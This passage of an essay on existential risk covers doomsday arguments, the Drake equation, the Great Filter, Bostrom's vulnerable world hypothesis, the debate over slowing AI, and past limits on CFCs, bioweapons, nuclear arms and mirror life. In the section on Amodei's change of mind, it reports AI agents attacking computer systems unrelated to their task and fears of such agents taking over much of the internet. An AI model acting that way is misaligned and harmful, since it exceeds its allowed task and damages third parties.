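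An early human who reasoned like Gott would have badly underestimated how long humanity would last, as Scientific American mentions. This objection is more popular but weaker, because any rule that is right for 95% of people has to be wrong for some, and Gott's is bound to fail for the very earliest.

### Sagan's reply

Sagan thought Gott's argument had a "strange, vaporish quality". He accepted that most times are ordinary, but thought we know too much about our own to treat it as a random moment. He argued that the power to destroy ourselves makes a very short future more likely than Gott calculates, and that the power to settle other worlds makes a very long one more likely too. He admitted that he couldn't tell which effect was larger.

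The pessimistic half of this reply is hard to reject. Applied to years, Gott's rule gives a 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years. Even the superforecasters' estimate, a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, would put two-fifths of that risk in the first 78 years. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) likewise point out in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* that a person who knows about nuclear weapons is not a random member of the species, and that the weapons might make a much longer history less likely.

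Gott argues against expecting a discovery to secure humanity's long-term future. If a discovery guaranteed humanity another billion years, nearly everyone would live after it, so you would be very unlikely to live in the century when it was made. He suggests that anyone who expects genetic engineering or intelligent machines to save the species should ask why they are not already genetically engineered or an intelligent machine themselves.

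The philosopher John Leslie developed a more careful form of this argument, which starts with whatever probabilities the other evidence supports. In Bostrom's example, you think there is a 5% chance that 200 billion people will ever live and a 95% chance that 200 trillion will. You then learn that you are roughly the 60 billionth. If you were equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, that birth rank is 1,000 times as likely in the smaller population, so the chance of the smaller population rises to about 98%.

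Kopf and colleagues show that the jump disappears completely if we also assume that your chance of existing is proportional to the number of people who ever live. The larger population then becomes 1,000 times more likely because it has more places for you, and 1,000 times less likely because your birth rank is so low, which puts you back at 5%. Leslie objected that this treats people as if they had once been souls waiting for a body. Bostrom thinks Leslie's argument ultimately fails too, but he warns against dismissing it for the wrong reasons. While this remains in dispute, birth rank is a poor reason to give up on a long future.

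### The most influential century

*Are we living at the hinge of history?*, by MacAskill, applies a similar starting point to influence. If humanity will last a million centuries, the chance that this century is the most influential is one in a million before we look at any evidence. To raise that chance to one in ten, we would need evidence about 110,000 times as likely if this century is the most influential as if it is not. MacAskill doubts the evidence is nearly that strong. He adds that people's knowledge and their ability to shape events have long been growing, so later generations will probably be even better placed to shape them.

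One reply, from Ord and others, is that the starting probability is too low. They think it should favour early centuries, because an early extinction would prevent everything that came later. Suppose only 100 centuries are real candidates, from the invention of weapons that could end humanity to the time when people have spread too widely for any weapon to reach them all. The starting probability is then one in 100, and evidence 11 times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false would raise it to one in ten.

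Another reply is that ordinary evidence often outweighs a tiny initial probability. A lottery ticket may have a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, but if a newspaper prints its number, the owner can be nearly certain of having won, because newspapers rarely misprint the winning number. Similarly, we can see that people have nuclear weapons, live on only one planet and are changing their technology very quickly. Few centuries in a long history could have all these features. I think these replies overcome the one-in-a-million figure, but they are better evidence that the present is unusual than that it is the *most* influential time. A later century with more knowledge and equally high stakes could easily be more influential.

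MacAskill's argument is not evidence that the present is safe, since many other centuries might be just as dangerous. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen draws a much gloomier conclusion from a similar starting point. Mogensen argues that if you are very unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live, you should be more confident that humanity will die out within a few hundred years. This is because the people who got humanity through this period will have been extraordinarily important if humanity lasts for millions of years, but not if it ends soon.

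Mogensen notes that this has much in common with Leslie's argument. Someone who accepts the cancellation described by Kopf and colleagues would probably reject this conclusion for the same reason, so it doesn't provide independent evidence of danger.

### The Drake equation and *L*

Gott also used his principle to explain why aliens haven't colonised the Earth. You live on your species' home planet, so if you are typical, a significant fraction of all intelligent observers must still live on theirs. This could be because most civilisations die out early, or because they last a long time but don't colonise other planets.

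Astronomers usually approach the question through an equation that Frank Drake wrote down in 1961 for a meeting about searching for radio signals:

Detectable civilisations in the galaxy = *R* × *f*<sub>p</sub> × *n*<sub>e</sub> × *f*<sub>l</sub> × *f*<sub>i</sub> × *f*<sub>c</sub> × *L*

*R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*<sub>p</sub> is the fraction with planets, and *n*<sub>e</sub> is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three terms are the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, the fraction of planets with life where intelligence evolves, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. Multiplying these six terms gives the number of new detectable civilisations per year. *L* is the average number of years they stay detectable. If a new one appears every ten years, as Sagan assumed in 1963, the number in the galaxy is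 a tenth of *L*.

Early estimates of *L* varied enormously. The people at Drake's meeting suggested values from 1,000 to 100 million years. The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner proposed about 6,500 years in 1961. He gave a 65% chance that a civilisation would destroy itself within about a century, a 20% chance that it would lose interest in technology after about 10,000 years, and a 15% chance that it would degenerate and die out after about 30,000. Sagan estimated ten million years and repeated the figure in a 1966 book with the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii. Shklovskii later became much more pessimistic and argued that humanity might be practically alone.

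None of these averages describes a typical civilisation. Von Hoerner's 6,500 years comes almost entirely from the 35% that avoid destroying themselves early. With Sagan's two outcomes, early destruction or very long survival, the average is much less representative still. The table assumes that a new civilisation appears every ten years and that all but a few perish after 300 years, while the rest last a billion years.

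| Share that last a billion years | Average lifetime | Civilisations in the galaxy now | Those less than 300 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million years | 1 million | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 years | 10,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,300 years | 130 | 30 |

In the first row, 99% of civilisations perish within three centuries, but the average lifetime is still ten million years. So even with a perfect count of the civilisations in the galaxy, we couldn't work out humanity's chance of survival unless we also knew how their lifetimes varied. *L* can also be much shorter than a civilisation's life, since a civilisation might switch from powerful broadcasts to cables and survive for millions of years afterwards.

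### The Great Filter

Astronomers have not detected any other civilisation. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the 1990s that this is a warning. For a planet to produce a civilisation that spreads visibly through the galaxy, it has to go through a long series of steps, including the origin of life, complex cells, large animals, tool use and finally expansion into space. There are billions of planets, but none seems to have completed the series nearby. At least one step must therefore be extremely difficult, and Hanson called whatever stops nearly all planets the Great Filter. (Rethink Priorities' Great *Filters* Hypothesis, that humanity may face several dangerous periods, is a different claim.)

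The filter may be behind us, in which case humanity has already been lucky. But if the early steps are easy, something usually stops civilisations at about our stage or soon afterwards, and self-destruction is an obvious candidate. Hanson therefore thought evidence of life elsewhere could be bad news. If life had started independently on Mars, the origin of life would probably not be the difficult step, and more of the filter might lie ahead.

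The lack of any sign of other civilisations limits only the chance of getting through *all* the steps. If one planet in a billion gets through them all, one in a billion might reach our stage and then always survive, or one in 1,000 might reach our stage and only one in a million of those survive. We can't work out which from our own existence, because any species able to ask the question has already passed the early steps, however difficult they were.

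### Why an empty sky is weak evidence

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the silence shouldn't have surprised anyone. Scientists know very little about some terms of the Drake equation, especially how often life begins. People usually put a single best guess into each term, which leaves out this uncertainty, and get a large number of civilisations.

Suppose the galaxy has ten billion suitable planets, and one living planet in 1,000 produces a detectable civilisation. Suppose also that life is equally likely to begin on one suitable planet in 100 or on one in 10<sup>20</sup>. There would then be either about 100,000 civilisations or, almost certainly, none besides ours. The average is about 50,000, but there is still a 50% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues put realistic ranges of uncertainty into the Drake equation and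 find a substantial chance that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe. We therefore don't need to suppose that civilisations destroy themselves to explain why we can't see any.

The silence is still some evidence that most civilisations don't survive, but it should worry us less the more likely it is that life is rare. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that life is common and, separately, a 50% chance that most civilisations survive. If both were true, we would expect to see somebody. We see nobody, which rules out that combination and lowers the chance that most civilisations survive from 50% to 33%. If you thought there was only a 10% chance that life is common, it would fall from 50% to just 47%.

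Recent work on *L* has the same limitation. In 2025 Manuel Scherf and Helmut Lammer argued that planets with the right atmosphere and moving continental plates are so rare that civilisations would have to last at least 280,000 years for even one other to exist now. This figure is not an estimate of how long civilisations actually last.

The astronomer Michael Garrett suggested in 2024 that AI might be the Great Filter. He thinks AI may develop much faster than the ability to live on several planets, so that civilisations typically stay detectable for less than 200 years. If a new civilisation arose every ten years, fewer than 20 would be detectable in the galaxy at any one time, which would fit our failure to find any. A galaxy where life hardly ever begins would fit that silence too. AI is also an awkward explanation because a machine that destroyed its makers might itself spread through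 space. To explain the silence, such machines would nearly always have to perish or stay quiet.

Even if we knew that most civilisations destroy themselves, we could infer very little from the silence about how long that takes. If a new civilisation appeared in the galaxy every ten years, about 20 would exist at any time if each lasted two centuries, and about 200 if each lasted twenty. Even 200 would be at most one for every 500 million stars, so astronomers could easily have missed them in either case. Yet for Thorstad, whether reducing today's risk has enormous value depends on whether the perilous period lasts two centuries or twenty.

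## Arguments for and against limiting technology

People have to decide whether to limit technology without knowing if the perilous period will last 200 years or 2,000. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-developed argument that a civilisation may eventually invent something it can't survive, unless it first changes how it governs itself.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far by luck rather than careful policy.

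Nuclear weapons are his main example of that luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. If governments had banned nuclear physics, physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. Governments would probably not have tried to ban glass until a few cities had been destroyed. In reality, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb, and the American government responded by building one as fast as it could.

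Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. The condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems when their own security is at stake.
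- People and states have varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, so someone could accept the hypothesis and still think existential risk is low. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

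He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | How the disaster happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | Nuclear arsenals that an enemy could wipe out by striking first |
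| 2b | Many people gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up | A climate so sensitive that it warms by 15°C or 20°C instead of 3°C |
| 0 | Responsible people use a technology that has a hidden fatal flaw | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

Nuclear scientists have already made the kind of mistake that a Type 0 catastrophe would require. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But they also calculated that a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954 would yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. A mistake like that in the 1945 calculation would have killed everyone if the atmosphere had been easy to ignite.

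A vulnerability can also end, as it would in the glass-and-battery case once people had an affordable way to prevent explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no such protection were possible, the world would stay vulnerable unless it lost the technology, and only better policing or governance could keep it safe. So if Bostrom's hypothesis is true, people can't expect to end the time of perils just by waiting.

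### The arithmetic of many hands

The risk from a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how many people can cause a catastrophe and how likely each is to do it. If *n* actors each have an independent chance *p* of causing one in a given year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the table, *p* is one in a million.

| Actors able to cause a catastrophe | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
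| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | more than 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | practically certain |

Nobody knows the true chance per person, but the table shows why Bostrom worries about destructive power becoming widespread. A technology that is tolerable when a thousand people control it could be fatal when a million do, even if people become no more malicious.

The risk depends on the number of actors multiplied by the chance that each will act, so reducing either by the same factor helps equally. But restricting access is usually easier than changing motives. Guarding a rare material might cut the number of actors from a million to a thousand, whereas nobody knows how to make people a thousand times less likely to want a massacre. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such motives would reduce Type 1 risk by only about 5–10%, because nobody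 knows how many attackers a disaster would require. If that number could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, halving the supply of attackers would prevent a disaster only if the number fell in a narrow part of that range.

Amodei adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people with the ability to cause mass harm have so far tended to lack the motive. Someone able to make a deadly virus probably has years of training, a promising career and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will give the same ability to people who lack the discipline to acquire it themselves. If 1,000 experts each had a one-in-ten-million chance of attacking in a given year, the risk of at least one attack that year would be 0.01%. If AI gave their abilities to a million other people with a one-in-a-million chance each, the risk would rise to about 63%.

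The assumption that people act independently is doubtful. Amodei points out that mass murderers copy one another, so one attack might make others more likely. An early attack that failed might also lead governments to tighten security before anyone tried again. He thinks the best objection is that would-be killers may not want to use biological weapons, which take months of patient work and might infect the attacker. He still considers this reluctance "very flimsy protection", because it would have to hold for millions of people over several years.

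The same arithmetic applies to people who mean well. Suppose 100 laboratories discover a dangerous method, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 87%. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. A rule that no laboratory may publish until others agree would lower that chance, even though every laboratory is careful.

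### Joy's relinquishment and Jonas's rule

In his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, but genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not. He feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He proposed *relinquishment*, which means giving up research in the most dangerous fields. Amodei quotes the essay and says it affected him deeply when he read it 25 years ago, but he rejects giving up whole areas of technology.

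In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued more generally that when forecasts about a powerful technology disagree and humanity's existence is at stake, people should give priority to the worse forecast. He reasoned that evolution proceeds by small steps, so life can survive its errors, while technology can make large changes that nobody can reverse. He also thought that people may risk their own lives but have no right to risk humanity's existence.

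Jonas's rule is useful when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but it fails when both choices carry a terrible forecast. Refusing to build advanced AI may avoid a catastrophe the AI could cause but leave humanity exposed to an engineered plague the AI could have stopped. Which forecast seems worse then depends on which disaster people think of first.

The rule is more convincing when we would lose little by giving up a technology. Amodei describes one such case, *mirror life*, which would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in existing life. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, so they could spread unchecked and, in the worst case, destroy all other life. Mirror-image molecules might make longer-lasting medicines, but this hardly justifies creating a whole organism that can reproduce, so it is easy to follow both Joy and Jonas here.

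### Five things a limit can restrict

A limit can apply to knowledge, development, access, use or pace.

| What it restricts | Example | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Keeping secret how to make a virus deadlier | Few other people are close to finding out | Someone may rediscover it or leak it |
| Development | Never creating mirror bacteria | The invention is dangerous as soon as it exists, and giving it up costs little | People must recognise the danger in advance |
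| Access | Guarding enriched uranium | An attacker needs something scarce | Useless if the ingredients are everywhere |
| Use | Capping carbon emissions | The technology has valuable uses, and others can detect misuse | Doesn't deter people who will accept any punishment |
| Pace | Limiting how fast companies improve AI | Safety research needs more time | Rivals may not slow down |

For nuclear weapons, limits on access and use make the most sense, because only states can easily make the material for them, and other countries can inspect those states' facilities. Bostrom would also discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers. A cheaper method that needed less energy and a smaller building would be easier to hide, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that risk.

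Preventing engineered pandemics requires tighter control of knowledge and access, because a single attacker might be enough to cause one. Bostrom suggests that governments could allow a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This would protect people only if the companies checked their orders. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Screening orders is a limit that would cost little and leave almost all legitimate research untouched.

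The pollution that causes climate change is easier to police because no single act of it is fatal. Governments can fine polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape. The difficulty is getting enough countries to agree.

AI is harder to address with a single kind of limit because it poses several dangers. Restrictions on use can stop a system from helping someone make a virus, but they protect less against a system that its own developers can't control. That danger may require limits on what is developed or how quickly.

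### The case against going back

In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan considers whether people should give up advanced technology, for example by living in a farming society that strictly controls new knowledge. He thinks such a society would be unstable, because people would still envy, compete and look for advantages, and technology would soon return. Preventing this would require a controlling elite, which he expects would abuse its power until people rebelled. The society would also be helpless when an asteroid or comet came.

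A return to hunting and gathering would be worse. Sagan estimated that the Earth could feed at most a few tens of millions of hunter-gatherers, less than 1% of today's population. He couldn't see how to reduce the population to that number without causing the catastrophes people were trying to avoid.

His points about instability and tyranny are stronger than his point about impacts. At his estimated rate of impacts, a 500-year retreat would carry a risk of about 0.25%, far below Ord's estimate of one in six per century. Impacts are therefore a good reason to reject a permanent retreat, but not one that lasts only until humanity is wiser.

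Bostrom also rejects a general retreat from technology. He defines technology broadly enough to include new ideas and institutions, so stopping its development would mean ending almost all invention. He considers this unrealistic, and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved.

In 2020 Ord thought that people worried about existential risk would waste their efforts by trying to slow technology down. He believed the problem was too little wisdom rather than too much technology, that almost nobody wanted slower progress, and that working directly on particular risks would do far more good. He also thought humanity needed better technology to survive natural dangers over millions of years. But he allowed that slowing down a little might be right if the whole world could make that decision together but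 couldn't become wiser. His later support for a moratorium on superintelligence is consistent with this view, because the moratorium would stop only one technology.

Limiting technology can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose limiting a technology for a year delayed cures and ten million people died as a result. Even if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the limit would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. Lost benefits are therefore a strong objection to limiting technologies that carry a tiny existential risk, but a weaker one if the risk is several per cent.

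Even a cheap limit is difficult to enforce. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, and Amodei says these account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. A competitor could save that money by not using filters, and Anthropic's filters wouldn't protect the public from that competitor's models. Each company would therefore have a reason to drop its filters, even if every company would prefer that all of them used filters.

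### Surveillance and permanent tyranny

Most of these objections don't apply to narrow limits, such as a ban on mirror life or a requirement to screen DNA orders. Narrow limits leave the rest of science free, cost much less and need less policing. But they work only against dangers that people recognise. On Ord's 2020 figures, perfect limits on every known danger would still leave a one-in-30 risk per century from unforeseen human-made ones. At that rate, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 20 centuries.

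Bostrom accepts that narrow limits are a sensible start, but he thinks only much stronger policing and global governance could protect against black balls in general. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1% of world output.

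The policing system would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If each made one attempt and a single success would be fatal, the police could miss at most about one attempt in 800,000 to keep the total risk to 1%.

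Bostrom argues against waiting until a particular black ball comes into view before building such a system. There might be only hours or days between a discovery and its misuse, whereas a reliable system would take years to build. He suggests that governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which any future ruler could switch on.

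A ruler with this system might be able to prevent any rebellion forever. The danger from surveillance could also outlast the danger that justified it. Suppose a new weapon carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe for 20 years, for a total of 18%, and surveillance would reduce this total to 2%. If nobody dismantles the system afterwards, and it has a 0.1% chance each year of producing a permanent tyranny, the two risks together would exceed the original 18% after about 180 years. So a short perilous period is a reason to avoid protections that would be hard to remove.

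Bostrom replies that engineers could design the system so that several independent groups must approve each use, and so that officials see only the information they need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one that frightened governments would build after an attack. This second reply is plausible, since people who have just lost several cities would probably accept almost any surveillance. But a calm government can also have bad intentions, and a later government might remove the safeguards. Bostrom says little about these dangers and offers no overall verdict on surveillance, so his paper is better read as a reason to take surveillance seriously than as a recommendation to adopt it.

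### Amodei's change of mind about slowing AI

The dispute over limits is now mostly about AI, and Amodei's position on slowing it changed in 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If one company refused to build powerful AI, he argued, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody had a way to make them keep an agreement. He thought democracies could achieve only "a slight moderation", by denying authoritarian countries advanced chips and the equipment to make them, then using the few years gained to develop AI more carefully.

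By September, Amodei (2026) wanted much more, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a group of AI agents from OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

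Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei said that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

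In November, Amodei (2026) still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. But while he had earlier expected at most a slight slowdown, he now proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

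In January Amodei had said that stronger evidence of danger might justify stronger action, and he believed he had since seen such evidence. But his main objection to slowing down had been that rivals would carry on, and evidence of danger removes that objection only if it also persuades the rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports Amodei's answer that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of slowing China. This is close to the January plan. It also means that without an agreement with China, the democracies can slow down only until they have used up their lead.

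Others in the industry also wanted to slow down. More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for AI development to slow down, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.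 This is a good objection to relying on the first step alone, but a weaker one to Amodei's November proposal, which would make evaluators and speed limits legal requirements.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's precautions are "woefully inadequate". Anthropic hopes that by leading the field it can persuade other companies to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that its success also encourages them to build superintelligence faster, and that copying its practices won't make up for this if the practices aren't good enough. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that AI companies should remain liable for harm their carelessness causes.

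In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball rejects the premise that AI threatens human survival and argues that the AI industry imposed this story on the public. He was writing after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Ball complains that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from, because people assumed that the technology's builders knew best. He thinks critics should challenge the industry's framing rather than argue over probabilities.

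Ball is right to question that assumption, but the worry did not come only from AI companies. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. Governments also can't avoid probabilities entirely, because a speed limit that would be reasonable if AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone might be a serious mistake if the chance were one in a million.

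## What happened when dangerous technologies were limited

The usual practical objection to slowing AI is that rivals would carry on anyway. People said the same about earlier technologies, and sometimes they were right. The limits on CFCs, genetic engineering, biological weapons and nuclear weapons are decades old, while efforts to limit mirror life and frontier AI (the most capable AI systems) have only just begun. For each of the six, this section covers what the limit forbade, who agreed to it, whether others could see a breach, whether the technology had a substitute, who broke the rule and what happened.

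### CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone. It took effect in 1989, and at first it required rich countries to freeze their use of these chemicals and later halve it. Governments soon strengthened it into a ban, which applied to rich countries from 1996 and to poorer ones from 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Countries that stayed out would have lost access to much of the trade in these chemicals. Rich countries also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to alternatives.

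Substitutes for CFCs became available quickly. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced it would stop making them, and it had replacements to sell. Many of the replacements turned out to warm the planet, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

Some producers cheated. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were making insulating foam with CFC-11 because it was cheap. China cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, but exposing the cheating still took about six years. The treaty still worked because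 the ozone layer could withstand six years of cheating by some factories.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. The group was most worried about giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and about putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria. It had no legal power to enforce the request, but scientists seem to have followed it.

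The moratorium lasted only about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules in 1976, but only for research it funded.

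Scientists sometimes broke the rules in minor ways, and some chose methods that the rules restricted less. In 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA in its work on the insulin gene before the Institutes had approved it. The following year the company Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria. They had built the gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells, partly because this faced fewer restrictions. As the years passed without an accident, the Institutes relaxed most of the rules.

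Scientists could accept the limit easily because they expected to resume soon and could do safer versions of the same experiments. The case is good evidence that a small profession can pause to prepare. It doesn't show that people will give up a valuable technology for good. It also doesn't show that the pause prevented a disaster, since the experiments may never have been very dangerous.

### Biological weapons

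The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, and almost every country has joined. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. His advisers doubted that germs were useful in battle, and the United States could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and was one of the convention's main sponsors. Yet soon after signing, it greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked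 on the programme.

In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, nearly exposing the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western experts found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

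No country has openly used biological weapons in war since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. But large-scale use was already rare, so it is hard to tell how much difference the convention made. The convention would not count as even a partial success if one of the Soviet Union's biological weapons had caused a global pandemic.

### Nuclear tests and arsenals

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. Other countries could detect a breach from its radioactive fallout. The agreement left out underground tests, because the two superpowers couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. They moved their tests underground, and the arms race continued. France and China refused to join. France kept testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980, and no country has done so since.

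A 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests has never taken legal effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed, have tested weapons since. Sensors around the world can detect all but very small explosions. Xiaodon Liang reports in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that American and Chinese officials met quietly this year to discuss American allegations that China had resumed testing.

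Limits on the weapons themselves have fared worse. A 1987 treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. Detecting the breach did not make Russia comply, and the United States left the treaty over it in 2019.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries without an agreed limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. They also mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic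 for six months.

Those six months passed without a new treaty. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. By August the two governments were not discussing the subject.

China has little reason to join the United States and Russia in freezing nuclear arsenals. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. A freeze would leave each of them with about eight times as many warheads as China. Donald Trump said in November that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether he would give up 2,000 of his.

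On 19 November, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes the declaration as symbolic. It set no timetable, and Vladimir Putin said it would not force countries to comply. The Arms Control Association saw one mildly hopeful sign: Xi Jinping didn't repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate. As of early December, no treaty limits any of the three arsenals.

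### Mirror life

Scientists warned as early as 1992 about mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but governments went on funding the field. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

In December 2024, an international group of 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural predators. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it. The accompanying technical report concluded that nobody should develop mirror bacteria. Several American funders have since said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life, and the earlier projects have shrunk or ended.

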